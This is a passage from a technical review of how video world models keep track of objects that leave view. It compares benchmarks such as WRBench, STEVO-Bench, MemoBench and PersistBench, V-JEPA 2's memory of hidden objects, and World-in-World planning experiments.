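Only 2,073 videos, about 22%, reached the last check. In many of the others, the target never left the picture. Counting those videos as successes would reward a model for ignoring the instruction to turn the camera, while counting them as failures would confuse poor camera control with poor memory. Lu and colleagues therefore leave them out of the final score and report separately how often each model produced a return they could judge.

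This rule can exclude a video in which an object vanishes for good, instead of counting it against the model, because there may be nothing to judge when the camera comes back. The final score therefore mostly reflects objects that returned in some form.

A model that reads video and text, Qwen-3.5-9B, does the judging by answering yes-or-no questions about each clip. WRBench uses the strength of each answer:

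$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{L_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{L_{\text{yes}}} + e^{L_{\text{no}}}}$$

where $L_{\text{yes}}$ and $L_{\text{no}}$ are the judge's log-scores for the two answers. Questions that look for an error count as $1 - p_{\text{yes}}$, and the video's score is the average. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the objects came back correctly. A judge that was completely undecided about every question would give 0.5.

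Lu and colleagues checked the automatic judge by asking people to compare pairs of videos. Its scores for the state of objects that returned to view ranked the two videos in the opposite order to the human annotators in 8 of 136 pairs.

### Objects that come back as they were

The table shows results for seven of the models. The last two columns give the scores for the target's state while it is in view and after it returns.

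| Model | Videos with a return clear enough to judge | State in view | State after return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3B | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14B | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| WanX2.1 Turbo | 1.0% | 0.651 | 0.777 |

Returning an object to view and showing it in the correct state seem to be separate abilities. GEN3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from a source video, returned the target far more often than any model that works from text alone, but the state of its returned objects was no more accurate than in Hailuo's videos. WanX2.1 Turbo has the highest score after return of all 23 models, but that score is based on only 1% of its videos.

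Models had the most difficulty with events in which something changed without moving. After the camera returned, GEN3C scored 0.711 when the event had moved an object and 0.559 when it had changed one in place. Lu and colleagues argue that current models store where things were but not what has happened to them since. For example, a record of the scene's surfaces can't include a fold that happened off camera. This explanation fits the scores but can't be complete, because in-place changes also lowered the models' position scores by an average of 0.114 while the object was in full view.

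WRBench is also a poor measure of how much the interruption itself harms the simulation. For 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher after the return than while the target is in view, even though looking away can't have improved the simulation. The two scores cover different videos and different moments, so the difference between them doesn't measure forgetting.

The same issue affects the benchmark's best-known result, that Wan-Fun 2.1's score after return fell from 0.66 to 0.62 when the model grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The larger model also returned the target more often. If both models ran the same tests, at least 24% of the larger model's judged videos come from tests in which the smaller model gave the judge nothing to score, and those tests may well be harder. If the larger model averaged 0.51 on them and matched the smaller model's 0.657 on the rest, its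 overall score would be 0.62 with no loss of ability. In the next version, Wan-Fun 2.2, the larger model again returned the target more often and scored slightly lower (0.649 against 0.664). These results are decent evidence that making the models bigger didn't fix the problem, but little evidence that it made the problem worse.

### The same events without an interruption

Ma and colleagues built STEVO-Bench, which makes the comparison that WRBench lacks. Each of its 225 tasks starts an everyday process, such as water filling a glass or a row of dominoes falling, and then hides it. Depending on the model, either the prompt describes cardboard being put in front of the camera or the light being switched off, or a camera command turns the view away and back. A video succeeds if the process has progressed, nothing physically impossible has happened and the rest of the scene is unchanged. Like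 WRBench, STEVO-Bench excludes videos in which the process never started or never went out of sight.

Ma and colleagues also ran the two strongest models, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, with the scene in full view throughout. Averaged over both models, the process progressed in 84.6% of these videos, compared with 17.4% of those with an interruption. The rate of full success was 46.2% in full view and 12.4% with an interruption. The two models' rates with an interruption are a little lower in the main results. The models can evidently simulate these processes, but they usually stop doing so when the process is out of sight.

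This is the clearest evidence that losing sight of an event causes the failure, because the models and the processes stay the same. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, since a prompt that also asks for a piece of cardboard is harder to follow. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is also unreliable on single videos. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time on whether a process had moved on, but because most videos fail, a judge can agree often by usually answering "no". On a measure that corrects for this, where 0.5 is chance, Gemini scored only 0.64, and people compared with one another scored 0.62. Such errors are too small to explain a fall of 67 percentage points, but the gap between Veo 3's success rate of 8.7% and Sora 2 Pro's 8.1% is too small to show which model is better.

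Models that accept camera commands did worse. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move around in, succeeded at none of the tasks, and the hidden process progressed in only 2.9% of its videos. Its videos also scored lowest on physics and scene consistency, so freezing hidden events was not its only problem. The other three camera-controlled models also failed every task, and none scored above 3.4% on progress.

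When such a model did simulate an event, it often stopped responding to the camera controls. In one example, the user keeps steering right while a rocket launches, but the camera tilts up to follow the rocket. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. To get varied camera paths, developers render footage of cameras moving through static scenes, and a model trained on this footage may learn that nothing else moves when the camera does.

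Adding a memory didn't help in the one case examined. VMem, which retrieves earlier views, reproduced the opening frame almost perfectly when the camera returned, although the process should have advanced in the meantime. This is the weakness of stored frames described earlier.

### Whether the object comes back at all

An object that comes back frozen is at least still there. MemoBench, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memobench*, introduced, tests for outright disappearance. It has 360 reference clips, 196 made in a game engine and 164 filmed indoors, and in each one a target goes out of view and returns. A model gets the first frame, the prompt and, if it can use one, the camera path. After the point where the target should be back, a detector searches each frame for anything that fits the target's description. The reappearance score is

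$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in D} p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of frames after the return, $D$ is the set of frames in which the detector finds something, and $p_i$ is its confidence.

The best of the ten models, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. A detector that found the object in every frame with a confidence of 0.58 would give the same result, so the score doesn't show that the object was missing from 40% of frames. It would help to know what the reference clips score. Wang and colleagues did score real video for LongWM-Bench. On their 100-point scales, real video scored about 98 for continuity between shots, and the best generated video scored 88.9. The gap was smaller for visual quality, where the best model was within two points of real footage.

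The reappearance score is lenient in other ways. A different mug of the same description would count as the original, and an ice cube would still count even if it should have melted by then. LTX-Video came third with 0.330, largely because it barely moved the camera, so its target never left the frame. Unlike WRBench, MemoBench doesn't remove such videos before averaging.

PersistBench provides a better way to determine where a hidden object should be. He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma (2026), in *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, cut ordinary views out of 360-degree video, which records every direction at once. In the view the model receives, an object is visible at first and then passes out of frame. The model has to generate a second view that follows the object throughout, and its output can be compared with the real second view, cut from the same recording. The benchmark contains 2,000 such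 pairs, and 12 models were tested on it.

One measure is the share of frames in which the object is still present and recognisable. Another compares its position with the true one:

$$\text{continuity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c_t - c_t^{\text{true}} \rVert}{\sqrt{A}}\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the centre of the object in frame $t$ and $A$ is the object's average area in the real view. For a square object, an error equal to its width gives 0.37.

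Every model for which He and colleagues could make the comparison did much worse once the object had left the input view, but the size of the drop varied widely. One model that reconstructs scenes in 3D preserved moving objects in 96% of frames while they were in the input view and in only 4% afterwards. For GEN3C, the figures were 96% and 87%. GEN3C projects content from earlier input onto the requested view and then fills in the gaps, and models that work this way generally had the best memory.

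GEN3C appears in three of these tests. It seldom loses an object altogether, but its continuity score for moving objects fell from 89% to 65%. A steady error of nearly half the object's width would produce that drop. In STEVO-Bench, GEN3C never carried a hidden process forward. If a robot left a kettle on the hob, it could rely on GEN3C to keep the kettle in the scene but not to predict that it would boil.

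Like Ma and colleagues, He and colleagues put much of the blame on training data, specifically videos in which the main object never leaves view. Argus, a model trained on varied 360-degree footage, was the best at keeping static objects (84% of frames) but kept moving ones in only 62%. *OmniPersist* (2026) takes the idea further by extracting training views from about 125,000 clips of 360-degree footage, including views in which the camera leaves a subject and returns to it once or twice.

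### Why PAN 2's scores are so much higher

These results seem hard to reconcile with those for PAN 2. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues (the PAN 2 team, not the MemoBench team) reported persistence scores of between 65.9% and 96.8% for six video models, with PAN 2 itself at 90.4%. They used extra questions to identify easy passes, such as an object that stays on a table only because the camera never left it.

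The main reason is probably that PAN 2's persistence test measures whether things keep their identity and state while out of sight, as a jar in a cupboard should. A model that freezes everything out of view would pass that test but fail WRBench, where the event has to continue. PAN 2's evaluation has a separate score for worlds that move on their own.

Unlike many video models, PAN 2 also uses a language model, Kimi-K3, to work out what should happen and write a timed script before it generates any video. If the script puts the cat on the bed at the eighth second, the video generator doesn't need to retain the information that the cat was about to jump. When Chen and colleagues passed the instruction straight to the generator, PAN 2's overall score across all the abilities they tested fell from 84.5% to 45.1%. They ran the other five models with prompt-rewriting programs too.

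Some of the difference may reflect progress in the models. The two benchmarks have no models in common, and PAN 2's evaluation covers newer ones, such as Seedance 2.5. Running the same models on both benchmarks would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions. PAN 2's scores also depend on an automatic judge, whose marks for single-action videos correlated at only 0.46 with those of human annotators.

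PAN 2 offers some evidence on whether training for persistence works. In its last training stage, a reward model scored the generated videos on questions that included object permanence. The persistence score after this stage was 93.1%, up from 91.1% two stages earlier. The released version, which averages the weights from before and after the reward stage, scored 90.4%, lower than before the gain. HyDRA was trained on artificial clips of objects leaving and re-entering the view, but it has the lowest score after return of all 23 models in WRBench. According to Lu and colleagues, it falls back on scenes like those in its training data when it has to show something it hasn't seen.

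A model with a high persistence score can still fail to simulate a whole plan. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 everyday plans of three to six steps, such as turning to pick up a hammer, turning back and putting it in a box. PAN 2, which did best of the six models, carried out 75.1% of the steps but completed every step in only 34.0% of its simulations. An agent using it to compare two plans would often get a rollout with at least one step missing.

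### State that the software throws away

Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, argues that WRBench and similar tests attribute to the model a fault in the surrounding software. A program that serves a language model can delete its working data after each request because it can rebuild that data from the text. Developers carried this design over to programs that run world models, but a world model's working data includes random numbers and stored memories that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

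The central experiment uses Cosmos3, a model that predicts each step from the current frame and an action. Lin saved the current frame and the state of the random-number generator, had the model generate something else, then restored both and continued. The result matched an uninterrupted run pixel for pixel. When Lin restored nothing, similarity to the uninterrupted run fell from 1 to 0.941. Restoring only the frame raised it to 0.983. Lin also achieved exact recovery with two models that keep more of the past, after saving the right data for each.

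Saving and restoring the model's state is useful for a planner, because a fair comparison of two plans has to start both rollouts from the same state. Without a saved copy, the second plan may start from a slightly different world. Saving or restoring took about 0.012 milliseconds, while generating a step took 1.85 seconds.

Lin's argument doesn't account for the WRBench results, though. Restoring a saved state takes the world back to the moment of saving, which works for a planner trying another option but not for an agent that has spent a minute in the next room. If the agent left a bath running, the restored bath is as empty as it was when the agent walked out, and a box the agent moved in the meantime is back in its old place. Lin accepts this, and claims only that software can return a world unchanged, not that it can simulate hidden events. WRBench also scores videos in which the camera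 leaves and returns within a single clip, and data deleted between requests can't explain failures there.

### Can an automatic judge see the mistake?

Most of these tests rely on a model that watches a video and answers questions about it. Choi and colleagues, who developed World Observer, object that such a judge often can't tell whether a returning object is where it should be. Because both the camera and the object have been moving, the object's position in the picture doesn't show how far it has travelled. The judge would have to work out the object's path in three dimensions, which these models do badly.

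In one example, an object stops moving while it is out of view. The judge answered "Yes" when asked whether the object's motion was consistent before, during and after that interval. In another, the judge accepted an object that had replaced the original.

Choi and colleagues instead measure how far the object moved while hidden, using segmentation and depth estimates to locate it in three dimensions. They compare that distance with the true one to detect an object that froze, and compare the motion with the object's path before it left view to detect a different object that took its place.

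If the objection is right, the models perform worse than the benchmarks suggest, because a judge that accepts frozen objects scores them too high. But two examples don't show how common the error is. WRBench's questions are also tied to the event in each scene, and a question about a definite outcome, such as whether the cat is on the bed, is easier to answer than a broad one about consistent motion. Measuring distance can't score changes that happen in place, such as someone folding a sheet of paper on a table, and these changes gave the models in WRBench the most trouble.

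PersistBench partly avoids the dispute because it compares positions with a real recording, but its presence score still relies on a model to confirm the object's identity.

### Cameras on rails

None of these benchmarks requires an agent to choose actions. A prompt or a preset path determines how the camera moves, and the score depends on the resulting images. The benchmarks also exclude world models that don't generate images, such as V-JEPA 2, whose memory researchers have to test by examining its internal representations.

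This matters because the same failure can ruin one decision without affecting another. In the doorway example, a model that brings everything back as it was would correctly predict that the box is still in the way, so it could do badly on WRBench and STEVO-Bench and still work well for this errand. But the same model would mislead a robot deciding whether it has time to fetch something while a bath fills. A model that makes objects vanish, the fault MemoBench is designed to detect, would be dangerous in both cases.

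The benchmarks also don't separate changes made by an agent from other changes. The events come from a prompt, so a good score doesn't show that a wall will stay up after an agent builds it and walks away.

Chen and colleagues also let an agent act inside PAN 2 in a few demonstrations, separate from their persistence test. In the longest, an agent built on Kimi-K3 had to cook pasta in a kitchen it had never seen. The agent took 19 actions over 294 seconds of generated video. The room kept changing between clips. The stove went from two burners to four, and the sink changed shape. The agent still found the pot, filled it, cooked the pasta and went back for a colander it had seen earlier, because a separate text memory recorded each object's location and state. The changes to the stove and sink didn't affect any choice the agent had to make.

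In another demonstration, the agent did act on a false belief, but not because the model had forgotten anything. The agent had to get a ball out of a tube with two caps, and only the world model had the information that the red cap was glued on. After watching a simulation of itself twisting the red cap, the agent wrongly concluded that the cap had come off, and it made three more attempts at that end of the tube before trying the other.

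Both demonstrations show that an agent can work inside a simulated world that isn't fully consistent. They don't show that its decisions were good, because PAN 2 also generated the outcomes. At one point, pasta appeared in the colander before the agent had drained it. Running the same 19 actions in a real kitchen would have tested whether they cook a meal. World-in-World, a benchmark that scores agents on whether they complete their tasks, comes closer to this test.

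## What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden object

V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta introduced in 2025, predicts abstract features instead of pictures. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared the features it predicts for a hidden region with the features that region should have. In the main test, the predictions lost a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds. They also lost a ball shut in a box, although another part of the model still encoded that the ball was inside. A version of V-JEPA 2 plans robot arm movements, but Xie and Alanwar didn't test it, so any effect on a robot's plans is an inference.

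### An encoder and a predictor

V-JEPA 2 has two parts. The encoder turns a video into tokens, each of which is a list of numbers (the features) describing a small patch of the picture over two frames. The predictor receives the tokens for the visible parts of a video and predicts the tokens for parts that a mask covers. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the two together on more than a million hours of internet video, minimising

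$$\left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the video with patches removed, $y$ is the full video, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. $\Delta$ marks the positions of the removed patches. $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and its outputs are the targets for the predictor. Only the removed patches count towards the error.

V-JEPA 2 predicts features, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Unlike a model trained for value equivalence, it tends to drop what is hard to predict, even when a decision depends on it.

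V-JEPA, an earlier version, seemed to have learned object permanence. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it on pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible. For instance, a ball rolled behind a screen and never came out. They used the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise. On a benchmark called IntPhys, the error was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. In an appendix, they suggested that the model might still struggle with a ball that appeared early in a clip and then went out of sight, but they did not test this.

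### Planning towards a picture of the goal

The planning version, V-JEPA 2-AC, keeps the encoder unchanged but has a new, larger predictor. Assran and colleagues trained this predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, in four-second clips. The predictor takes the features of a frame, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the features of the next frame.

To set a task, someone gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the action whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture:

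$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left\lVert P(a;\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

where $z_k$ holds the features of the current frame, $s_k$ is the arm's position and $z_g$ holds the features of the goal picture. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. It looks one step ahead and replans after every action. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds.

Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two labs that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. The table gives average success rates.

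| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

For picking and placing, the robot received three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so the pictures supplied much of the long-range plan.

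### Two scenes that differ in one place

Xie and Alanwar tested the original V-JEPA 2 with its original predictor. They rendered scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Halfway through, the ball either keeps moving or vanishes, and the two versions are identical in every pixel outside the ball's path.

They removed the tokens along this path from that moment on and had the predictor fill them in. The remaining input was the same for both versions, so any information about the ball had to come from the earlier frames. They then compared the predicted tokens with the encoder's tokens for each complete scene. If the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball, they counted the ball as present.

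A model with no memory would probably score close to zero on this test, not 50%, because it would fill the gap with background, which resembles the scene without the ball. Xie and Alanwar measured this baseline using scenes that never contained a ball. The table shows how often the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it, over 60 scenes, by time since the ball was last visible. The sizes listed are encoder sizes.

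| Ball and model size | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, 300 million parameters | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving, 600 million | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving, 1 billion | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Moving, never drawn (600 million) | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary, 300 million | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Stationary, 600 million | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary, 1 billion | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
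| Stationary, never drawn (600 million) | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

All three models lost the moving ball by the second step, which begins at 0.27 seconds. They kept the stationary ball in some scenes, the middle-sized model most often. Keeping a stationary ball doesn't require calculating where it has gone, and a program that copied the last visible tokens would have scored about 97%.

Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that the models lose the ball because the predictor fills the gap from the surrounding background at the same instant instead of using earlier frames. In the main test most of the frame stays visible, while the training masks hide about 90% of it and cover the same region in every frame. When Xie and Alanwar masked the region throughout the clip, the models still lost the ball within half a second. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the frame, the middle-sized model kept the ball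 for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. The hypothesis therefore fits the results for only one of the three models.

They also tested a simple version of the pan in the cupboard. An opaque box closed over the ball, moved or stayed put, and opened between half a second and three seconds later. When the box opened, the middle-sized model's prediction contained the ball in at most 5% of scenes if the box had moved and at most 17% if it had stayed put.

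### In the encoder but not in the prediction

The encoder does much better with the same boxes. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier to tell from the tokens of a closed, moving box whether a ball was inside. It was right 91% to 100% of the time for the full 3.5 seconds they tested. They trained a similar classifier on the encoder's tokens for the opened box and applied it to the predictor's output. It found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays.

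The encoder processes a whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball goes into the box, so this result doesn't mean that it carries information about the ball from one clip to the next. The predictor has access to tokens from the same frames but mostly fails to use this information.

Some of it does reach the output. A new classifier, trained on the predictor's output itself, could almost always tell scenes that had contained a ball from scenes that had not. To measure how much of the ball remained in the right place, Xie and Alanwar calculated how far the prediction $\hat{z}$ lies along the line from the empty scene to the scene with the ball:

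$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 matches the empty scene, and an $\alpha$ of 1 matches the scene with the ball. For a moving ball in the middle-sized model, $\alpha$ was 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. After nearly three seconds it was still 0.33.

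A faint trace could still be enough for a planner to rank its plans correctly. Suppose the goal picture shows a ball, one plan leads to the ball and another leads to an empty spot. Even if the prediction for the first plan lies only a third of the way towards the ball, it can still be closer to the goal than the prediction for the second. But the gap between the plans is smaller, so other errors in the model can more easily reverse their order.

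The encoder also loses the hidden object in videos of real hands. Xie and Alanwar added an artificial coin to videos of open palms. A classifier could read the coin from the encoder's tokens with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% after the hand closed.

### Teaching the predictor about boxes

The failure with boxes was easy to fix with training. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. This took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Afterward, the model's prediction contained the ball in 100% of scenes in which a moving box opened after half a second, up from 5%, and in 100% at every longer delay. For boxes that had never held a ball, the prediction contained one in 0% of scenes, so the model had not simply learned to put a ball in every box.

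The training scenes came from the same rendering program as the test, so a perfect score isn't surprising. With backgrounds taken from real video, the retrained model scored between 85% and 97%. In a separate test without a box, the retrained model's predictor still included the ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap, even though the end of the clip showed that the ball had gone. Xie and Alanwar didn't measure whether the retraining made the model worse at anything else, including planning.

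Further training changed how the model retained hidden objects. After another 16,000 steps on real video, with masks that covered the same region in every frame, the smallest model retained a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still usually lost a stationary one. When the training mixture included masks that appeared partway through the clip, the model retained the stationary ball but tended to keep the moving one fixed where it was last seen, much as video models do when the camera turns away and back. Predicting features therefore doesn't by itself make a model forget hidden objects.

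### A physics score that rises anyway

The middle-sized V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's tests, although it lost a moving ball almost at once. One possible reason for the score is that the model predicts 14 frames from two. If the ball is visible in those two frames, the model can predict where it should reappear without keeping track of it through the frames in between.

Training on boxes raised the score to 93.3%, but this alone may not show that the model had learned object permanence. Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor on similar scenes without the box masks, in three versions.

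| Extra training | IntPhys score | Predictions that contain the boxed ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | at most 17% |
| Balls in boxes | 93.3% | 100% |
| Moving objects, no box masks | 94.3% | at most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | at most 30% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | at most 30% |

Training on moving objects without box masks raised the IntPhys score as much as training on balls in boxes did. Even training on objects that jumped about at random raised it. Training on real hands lowered it. Two models that learned to tell whether a closed hand held a coin scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys, below the 50% expected from guessing.

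The order of the last three rows depends on the scoring rule. Xie and Alanwar couldn't reproduce the published scores with the rule that Garrido and colleagues mainly used, so their comparison of the rules is less certain. Under either rule, a model could score higher on IntPhys without learning to keep track of a ball in a box, so the main result doesn't depend on this comparison.

This makes it harder to judge methods that rely on such scores. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attached a memory of earlier frames to a frozen V-JEPA 2 predictor. Accuracy on IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys, rose from 52.6% to 54.4%. The gain is small, and it would take a test like Xie and Alanwar's to show that the model now keeps information about hidden objects.

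### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar ran similar tests on two models that work differently. VideoMAE fills in missing pixels instead of features. Its large version kept the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions lost it immediately.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, from Nvidia, predicts the next tokens of a video from the earlier ones. Xie and Alanwar measured the probability the model assigned to a ball being there when a box opened, and compared it with the probability in scenes where the ball had left the picture just as the box closed. The probability was higher than in the comparison in 87% of 30 scenes when the box had stayed still for about two seconds, but in only 23% when the box had moved.

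The result for Cosmos depends on the comparison scene. When that scene contained a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos also seemed to retain the ball in the moving box. Evidently it predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, but not inside the box. Both Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 had difficulty with a moving box, so the problem isn't specific to models that predict features.

Assran and colleagues also planned robot movements with a 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model, which took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. The memory test used a different model, so its results can't explain these failures.

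### Would a robot plan badly?

The planning version of V-JEPA 2 might retain more information about a hidden object than the original does. Its predictor is a separate network that predicts each new frame as a whole, so it can't fill a gap from the surrounding background in the same frame. The original loses the ball, possibly because it fills gaps this way.

But the planner, as Assran and colleagues describe it, cannot use such a memory. The encoder processes each frame separately, so its features for a closed box contain no information about what went in earlier. Each plan also starts from the current frame alone, so a robot that put a cup in a box a minute ago would have no record of it, however good the predictor was. The planner looks only one step ahead, though, so it has little time to lose an object during a rollout.

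None of the published tasks requires the robot to remember a hidden object. Reaching a position involves no object, and in the grasping tasks the object is in front of the camera. The fingers may cover part of a cup while the arm carries it, but the rest is in view and the planner receives the gripper's state directly. The model's predictions, decoded into pictures, show the cup moving with a closed gripper and staying where it is when the gripper is open. Assran and colleagues attribute the failed grasps to imprecise movements, such as missing the rim of the cup.

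Fetching a cup from a closed drawer would be different, as would choosing between two boxes after seeing the cup go into one. The drawer also requires a longer plan, because opening it may not make the scene look more like a picture of the cup on the table.

Newer versions mostly do the same kind of task. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters that can look back eight steps. With the smaller models, the robot often opened its gripper by accident and dropped the object, while with models of at least 2 billion parameters it kept the gripper closed. The smaller models may have lost track of the object, or they may just have been bad at predicting the effect of opening the gripper.

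*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that a planner using V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, succeeded in 35% of simulated arm tasks and never placed an object. With a predictor organised around separate objects, overall success rose to 86% and success at placing objects to 77%. The predictor clearly matters for planning, but the two systems differ in much more than what they remember.

Some newer tests do involve hidden objects. In Occluded Push, described in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot arm must push an object that may be behind an obstacle to a target area. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the goal itself may be out of sight. Its model predicts several possible futures, and the planner explores the places where these differ most. The paper reports success rates up to 22% better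 than those of an earlier model, LeWorldModel. Exploring makes sense when the robot never saw where the object went, but it wastes time when the robot put it there itself.

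## Choosing actions with video models: the World-in-World experiments

Few experiments carry out the actions that agents choose using a video model's predictions. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and found only four that turn predictions into actions and score the result. One of the four is *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its agents usually did better with a video model to plan with than without one, although the videos were often wrong. But the experiments neither measured nor varied object persistence, so they don't show how much worse an agent does when its video model forgets objects.

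### Propose, simulate, revise

In one of the tasks, image-goal navigation, the agent gets a photograph taken somewhere in a simulated house and plans in a loop to reach the spot where the camera stood.

1. A vision-language model (a model that reads pictures and text) receives the current view and proposes three plans of up to five moves. A move is a step forward of 0.2 metres, a turn of 22.5 degrees or a stop.
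2. A program translates each plan into the kind of input the video model takes, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or the moves themselves.
3. The video model generates a video of what the agent would see under each plan.
4. The vision-language model scores the videos and picks the plan with the highest score.
5. The agent carries out the first three moves of that plan, looks at the real result and starts again.

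As with V-JEPA 2's planner, each rollout starts from the current view alone, so the model has no record of a room the agent has just left. Some versions receive a 360-degree panorama, which also shows what is behind the agent.

### Four tasks and their results

The table compares each agent without a world model to the same agent with the best-performing one. The vision-language model was Qwen2.5-VL-72B throughout.

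| Task | Size | Plans per decision | Without a world model | With the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 551 episodes, 29 scenes | 2 plans of 4 moves | 50.27% | 64.79% |
| Image-goal navigation | 144 episodes, 87 scenes | 3 plans of 5 moves | 35.42% | 46.53% |
| Question answering | 184 questions, 54 scenes | 3 plans of 14 moves | 45.7 out of 100 | 48.6 out of 100 |
| Arm manipulation | 200 episodes, 4 tasks | 5 plans of 5 actions | 44.5% | 46.5% |

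In the recognition task, the agent has to name an object that is mostly hidden or seen from an extreme angle. It can make up to ten decisions before answering. The videos guide its moves and also serve as extra pictures of the object, so some of the 14.5-point gain may come from the extra pictures rather than from better moves.

Image-goal navigation is a cleaner test of choosing actions, because the agent uses the videos only to choose its moves. The best model raised the number of successful episodes from 51 to 67. The agent did better with each of the 17 models than without one, though the weakest model added only one successful episode and all 17 comparisons use the same baseline run.

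In the question-answering task, the agent explores a home and then answers a question such as how many cushions are on the red sofa. This task has the longest rollouts and only a small gain. The agent uses the predicted views as evidence, so a view that left out a cushion could lead directly to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

The arm has to push buttons, slide a block to a coloured target, fit a piece onto a square peg and stack cups. The best world model added four successes in 200 episodes, and most of the models without extra training added none or lost one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. The vision-language model also received the objects' exact positions, so it had less to learn from a video than a planner working from pictures alone would.

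### A weaker planner gains more

The same world model nearly doubled the arm's success rate, from 24.0% to 44.7%, when paired with a different planner. This planner was a diffusion policy, which generates arm movements by gradually removing noise, and it was trained on 120 demonstrations of each task. Both figures cover only three of the four tasks, because the policy could not reliably learn to stack cups, so they aren't directly comparable with the 46.5% in the table.

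The policy's training may explain much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues removed its text input to get varied proposals, so on its own it has no information about which colour of target the instruction names. The vision-language model that scores the videos has that information, so it could pick the right proposal from a video that roughly shows which target the block is heading for, even if the contact between gripper and block looked wrong.

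Weak planners gained more in navigation too. A program that picks moves at random, subject to a few rules against turning back and forth, reached the goal in 2.08% of episodes on its own and in 22.92% with a world model. In recognition, the same program rose from 39.02% to 62.98%, slightly above the vision-language model's 62.61% with the same world model. A planner that starts with poor proposals benefits from almost any information about where they lead, so a large gain isn't good evidence of an accurate model.

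### Obeying the moves matters more than looking good

A video can look convincing but show the wrong thing. An earlier version of *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows videos that several models generated for a plan of only forward moves. Some drift to one side or show invented scenery. A planner that scores such a video is evaluating a different plan from the one the agent will carry out.

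Zhang and colleagues compared two possible predictors of success in the recognition task. They measured visual quality with programs trained to match people's ratings of images. They measured controllability, or how well the video follows the moves, as

$$1 - \mathrm{LPIPS}(o, \hat o)$$

where $o$ is the view the agent would really have after the moves, $\hat o$ is the predicted view, and LPIPS is a measure of how different two images look, computed from a neural network's features. Success rose more clearly with controllability than with visual quality.

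This measure doesn't separate failures of control from failures of persistence, because a predicted view also differs from the real one if the model turns correctly but leaves out the sofa. The best recognition score is an exception to the pattern. It came from Runway Gen4, a commercial video model that took only text prompts and had no extra training for the task. Image quality may matter more in recognition because the agent also uses the predicted images as evidence.

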